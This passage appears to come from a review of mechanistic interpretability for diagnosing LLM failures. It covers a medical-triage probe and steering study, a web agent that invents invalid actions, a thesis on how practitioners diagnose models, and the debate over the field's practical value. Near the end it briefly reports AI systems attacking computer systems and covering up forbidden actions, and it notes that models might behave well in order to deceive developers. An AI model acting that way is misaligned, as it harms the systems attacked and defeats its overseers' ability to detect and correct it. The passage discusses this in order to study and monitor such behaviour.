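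Basu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to identify 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the strongest of them did not change any result. They suggest that later layers compensated. Changing random features had no effect either, so the edits may also have been too weak. They had built a small autoencoder themselves, so the result is weak evidence about better ones.

The last two rows describe nearly the same method. The researchers call the first one activation patching, but they did not copy activations from another run. In both cases, they subtracted the average activations for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and pushed the model in that direction. At a moderate strength, a random push corrected 3 misses and broke 9 detections, so the direction did carry useful information. But the researchers computed and tested it on the same 144 cases, so it might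 do worse on new patients.

Even the best repair would raise the number of detected hazards only from 65 to 80 out of 144. The published results also do not include its effect on the 256 harmless cases, where making the system more likely to report hazards could easily cause false alarms.

### How much did the model know?

Basu and colleagues argue that Qwen had nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but failed to act on it. Their evidence is a probe with an AUC of 0.982. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUC and report a gap of 53 percentage points.

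This exaggerates the gap because the two numbers measure different things. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of all the cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were right for 281 of 400, or 70%.

The scoring widened the gap further. A reply counted as detecting a hazard only if it contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". Qwen often addressed the care coordinator rather than the patient, and advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider did not count. When the researchers accepted more phrases, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105, so about half of the supposed misses had been adequate replies in different words.

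Basu and colleagues point out that the scoring was equally strict before and after steering. But the scoring also determined which replies counted as errors, so the steering direction may partly capture differences in wording, such as "call your doctor" versus "contact the provider". Some of the 19 corrections may have changed only the wording.

The probe may also have been distinguishing physician-written cases from real messages, an easier task than recognising hazards. Of the 200 physician-written cases, 132 contained a hazard, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe that could only tell which set a case came from would be right 80% of the time. Probes were already about 95% accurate in the first layer, which suggests that simple features of the text were enough. Testing the probe separately on each set would show how much it depended on the difference in style between them.

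Some gap probably remains after these corrections, because Qwen still missed 39 hazards under the looser scoring. But as with counting, the probe's success does not show that the model itself had reached the right answer.

### A web agent that invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods to an agent on live websites. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, received a task, a description of the current page and a list of available actions, from which it had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it produced an action that was not on the list.

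For example, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Many of the other items it made up were labelled "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The agent seems to have chosen a plan that would make sense on a typical website, then written the action the plan needed, whether or not this page offered it.

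A probe could often predict the error before the agent had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. The signal became much stronger once the agent began writing the part of the action that identifies a page element. The researchers then steered along the probe's direction at each of these points.

| Where they steered | Format of the action list | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
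|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Original | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| While writing the action | Original | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| While writing the action | Numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% |

If the middle row held for all the agent's steps, steering would cut the share of invented actions from about 33% to 9.5%, a much better repair than any in the triage study. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 41 invented actions, of which steering fixed 35, so the true fix rate could be noticeably higher or lower. An action also counted as fixed if its replacement was on the list, even if the replacement was useless for finding a Tesla.

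A conventional program could catch all these errors by comparing the agent's action with the list and prompting the agent again if there was no match. Like the steering, it could not make the agent choose well. The web agent is therefore a better test of whether internal methods can explain a failure than of whether they are needed to prevent it.

### Why the repair did not explain the failure

The steering result shows that activations along the probe's direction affect whether the agent invents an action. It does not show which parts of the network produced those activations or what on the page led to them. The drop from 85% to 58% when only the layout of the list changed suggests that the direction partly represents the format, as well as whatever makes the agent ignore the list.

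To find the responsible components, Aghzal and colleagues made attention heads stronger and feed-forward blocks weaker, in about forty combinations. The best combination fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. They also tried to cause the error by amplifying one block at a time. The resulting invalid actions were often garbled strings of characters, unlike the plausible "Search make, model, or keyword" that the agent invented on its own. A block that produces invalid actions when amplified is therefore not necessarily involved in the agent's original error.

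Finding which part of the input caused the error was just as hard. Adding noise to the action list roughly halved the probability that the agent would write "Search", while adding noise to the task description hardly changed it. The list therefore mattered, but this test did not show what about the list caused the error. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier and could recover it from its history when the list was unreadable.

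Activation patching needs two runs that differ in only one way. For counting, researchers can do this by changing the commas in a row to spaces. On the web, a valid action and an invented one usually come from different sites, with different tasks and histories, so copying activations from one run to the other changes all of these at once.

The researchers tried to make matching pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list and rerunning the step. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these reruns. Even when the runs began on the same page, they soon diverged. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs 28% of the time, and only about half of the words found on either page appeared on both. After that, a difference in activations might come from the original change or from the agent seeing a different page.

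An investigator can avoid some of this by restoring the agent to the same moment, changing one thing, and comparing only the next action, as one could with the PocketOS session. This works best when the failure depends on a single decision. If the agent committed to a bad plan five steps earlier, the investigator has to find that step first, and reading the log is an unreliable way to find it.

### How practitioners combine the evidence

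All of these trials test one method at a time, but someone investigating a real failure can use several. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) watched eight practitioners use a prototype toolkit that combined ordinary evaluations with internal methods.

Beekman borrows the medical distinction between symptoms and signs. A symptom is a bad output that anyone can see, while a sign is evidence that usually takes an instrument or expertise to find. A recurring combination of symptoms and signs is a failure pattern. For the court's agent, the deleted files would be the symptom, and activations dominated by the old case number would be a sign. If the two occurred together in many files, the firm would have a pattern worth testing.

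All eight practitioners first ran an ordinary evaluation to see how the model normally performed, then examined it more closely. They compared different inputs, scores and internal readings, and tested their ideas by comparing runs. This is sensible because a strange activation means little until someone knows whether it also occurs when the model succeeds.

Three problems limited the participants' progress. They had too little guidance on what the internal results meant or how to act on them, the toolkit made it hard to refine and rerun tests, and unexplained computing limits interrupted their work. The lack of guidance resembles the AI auditor's failure to follow up on the features about programming problems. Eight people using one prototype cannot represent the profession, and the findings describe how they worked, not whether their diagnoses were correct.

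### The dispute over practical worth

Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network's behaviour through its internal workings. Critics say its explanations are incomplete and its methods have worked best on small, artificial tasks. The triage and web-agent results support both complaints, although both studies used models with only seven or eight billion weights. Basu and colleagues conclude that safety plans should not assume that someone who can read a model's internal state can also correct its errors.

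Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 to work on problems where it could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to work at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

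Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

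Neither team has concluded that looking inside models is pointless. Lindsey argues that the need for it is growing, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators learn less by reading it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that tests of behaviour are not robust against a model that behaves well to deceive its developers, but they think it unclear whether current internal methods are good enough to fill the gap.

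Defenders can also argue that a partial diagnosis is useful if it locates a fault, even if it doesn't explain why the fault arose. Copying activations corrected failed additions, and shifting running counts changed three models' answers. Neither result explained the whole failure, but each ruled out some possible causes.

The two sides disagree less once monitoring and diagnosis are separated. A monitor needs only a reliable correlation with failure. The web agent's probe could flag risky steps for review, and Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe to send doubtful cases to a person. Blaming a component or redesigning the training requires evidence of a cause, and that evidence is much weaker.

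Investigators could test the defenders' case directly on failures whose causes a developer has already found by retraining the model. Two groups would receive the same model and logs, but only one would have tools for examining the model's internals, and each would name the cause before seeing the answer. Trials so far have instead used planted flaws, prompt edits or repairs.
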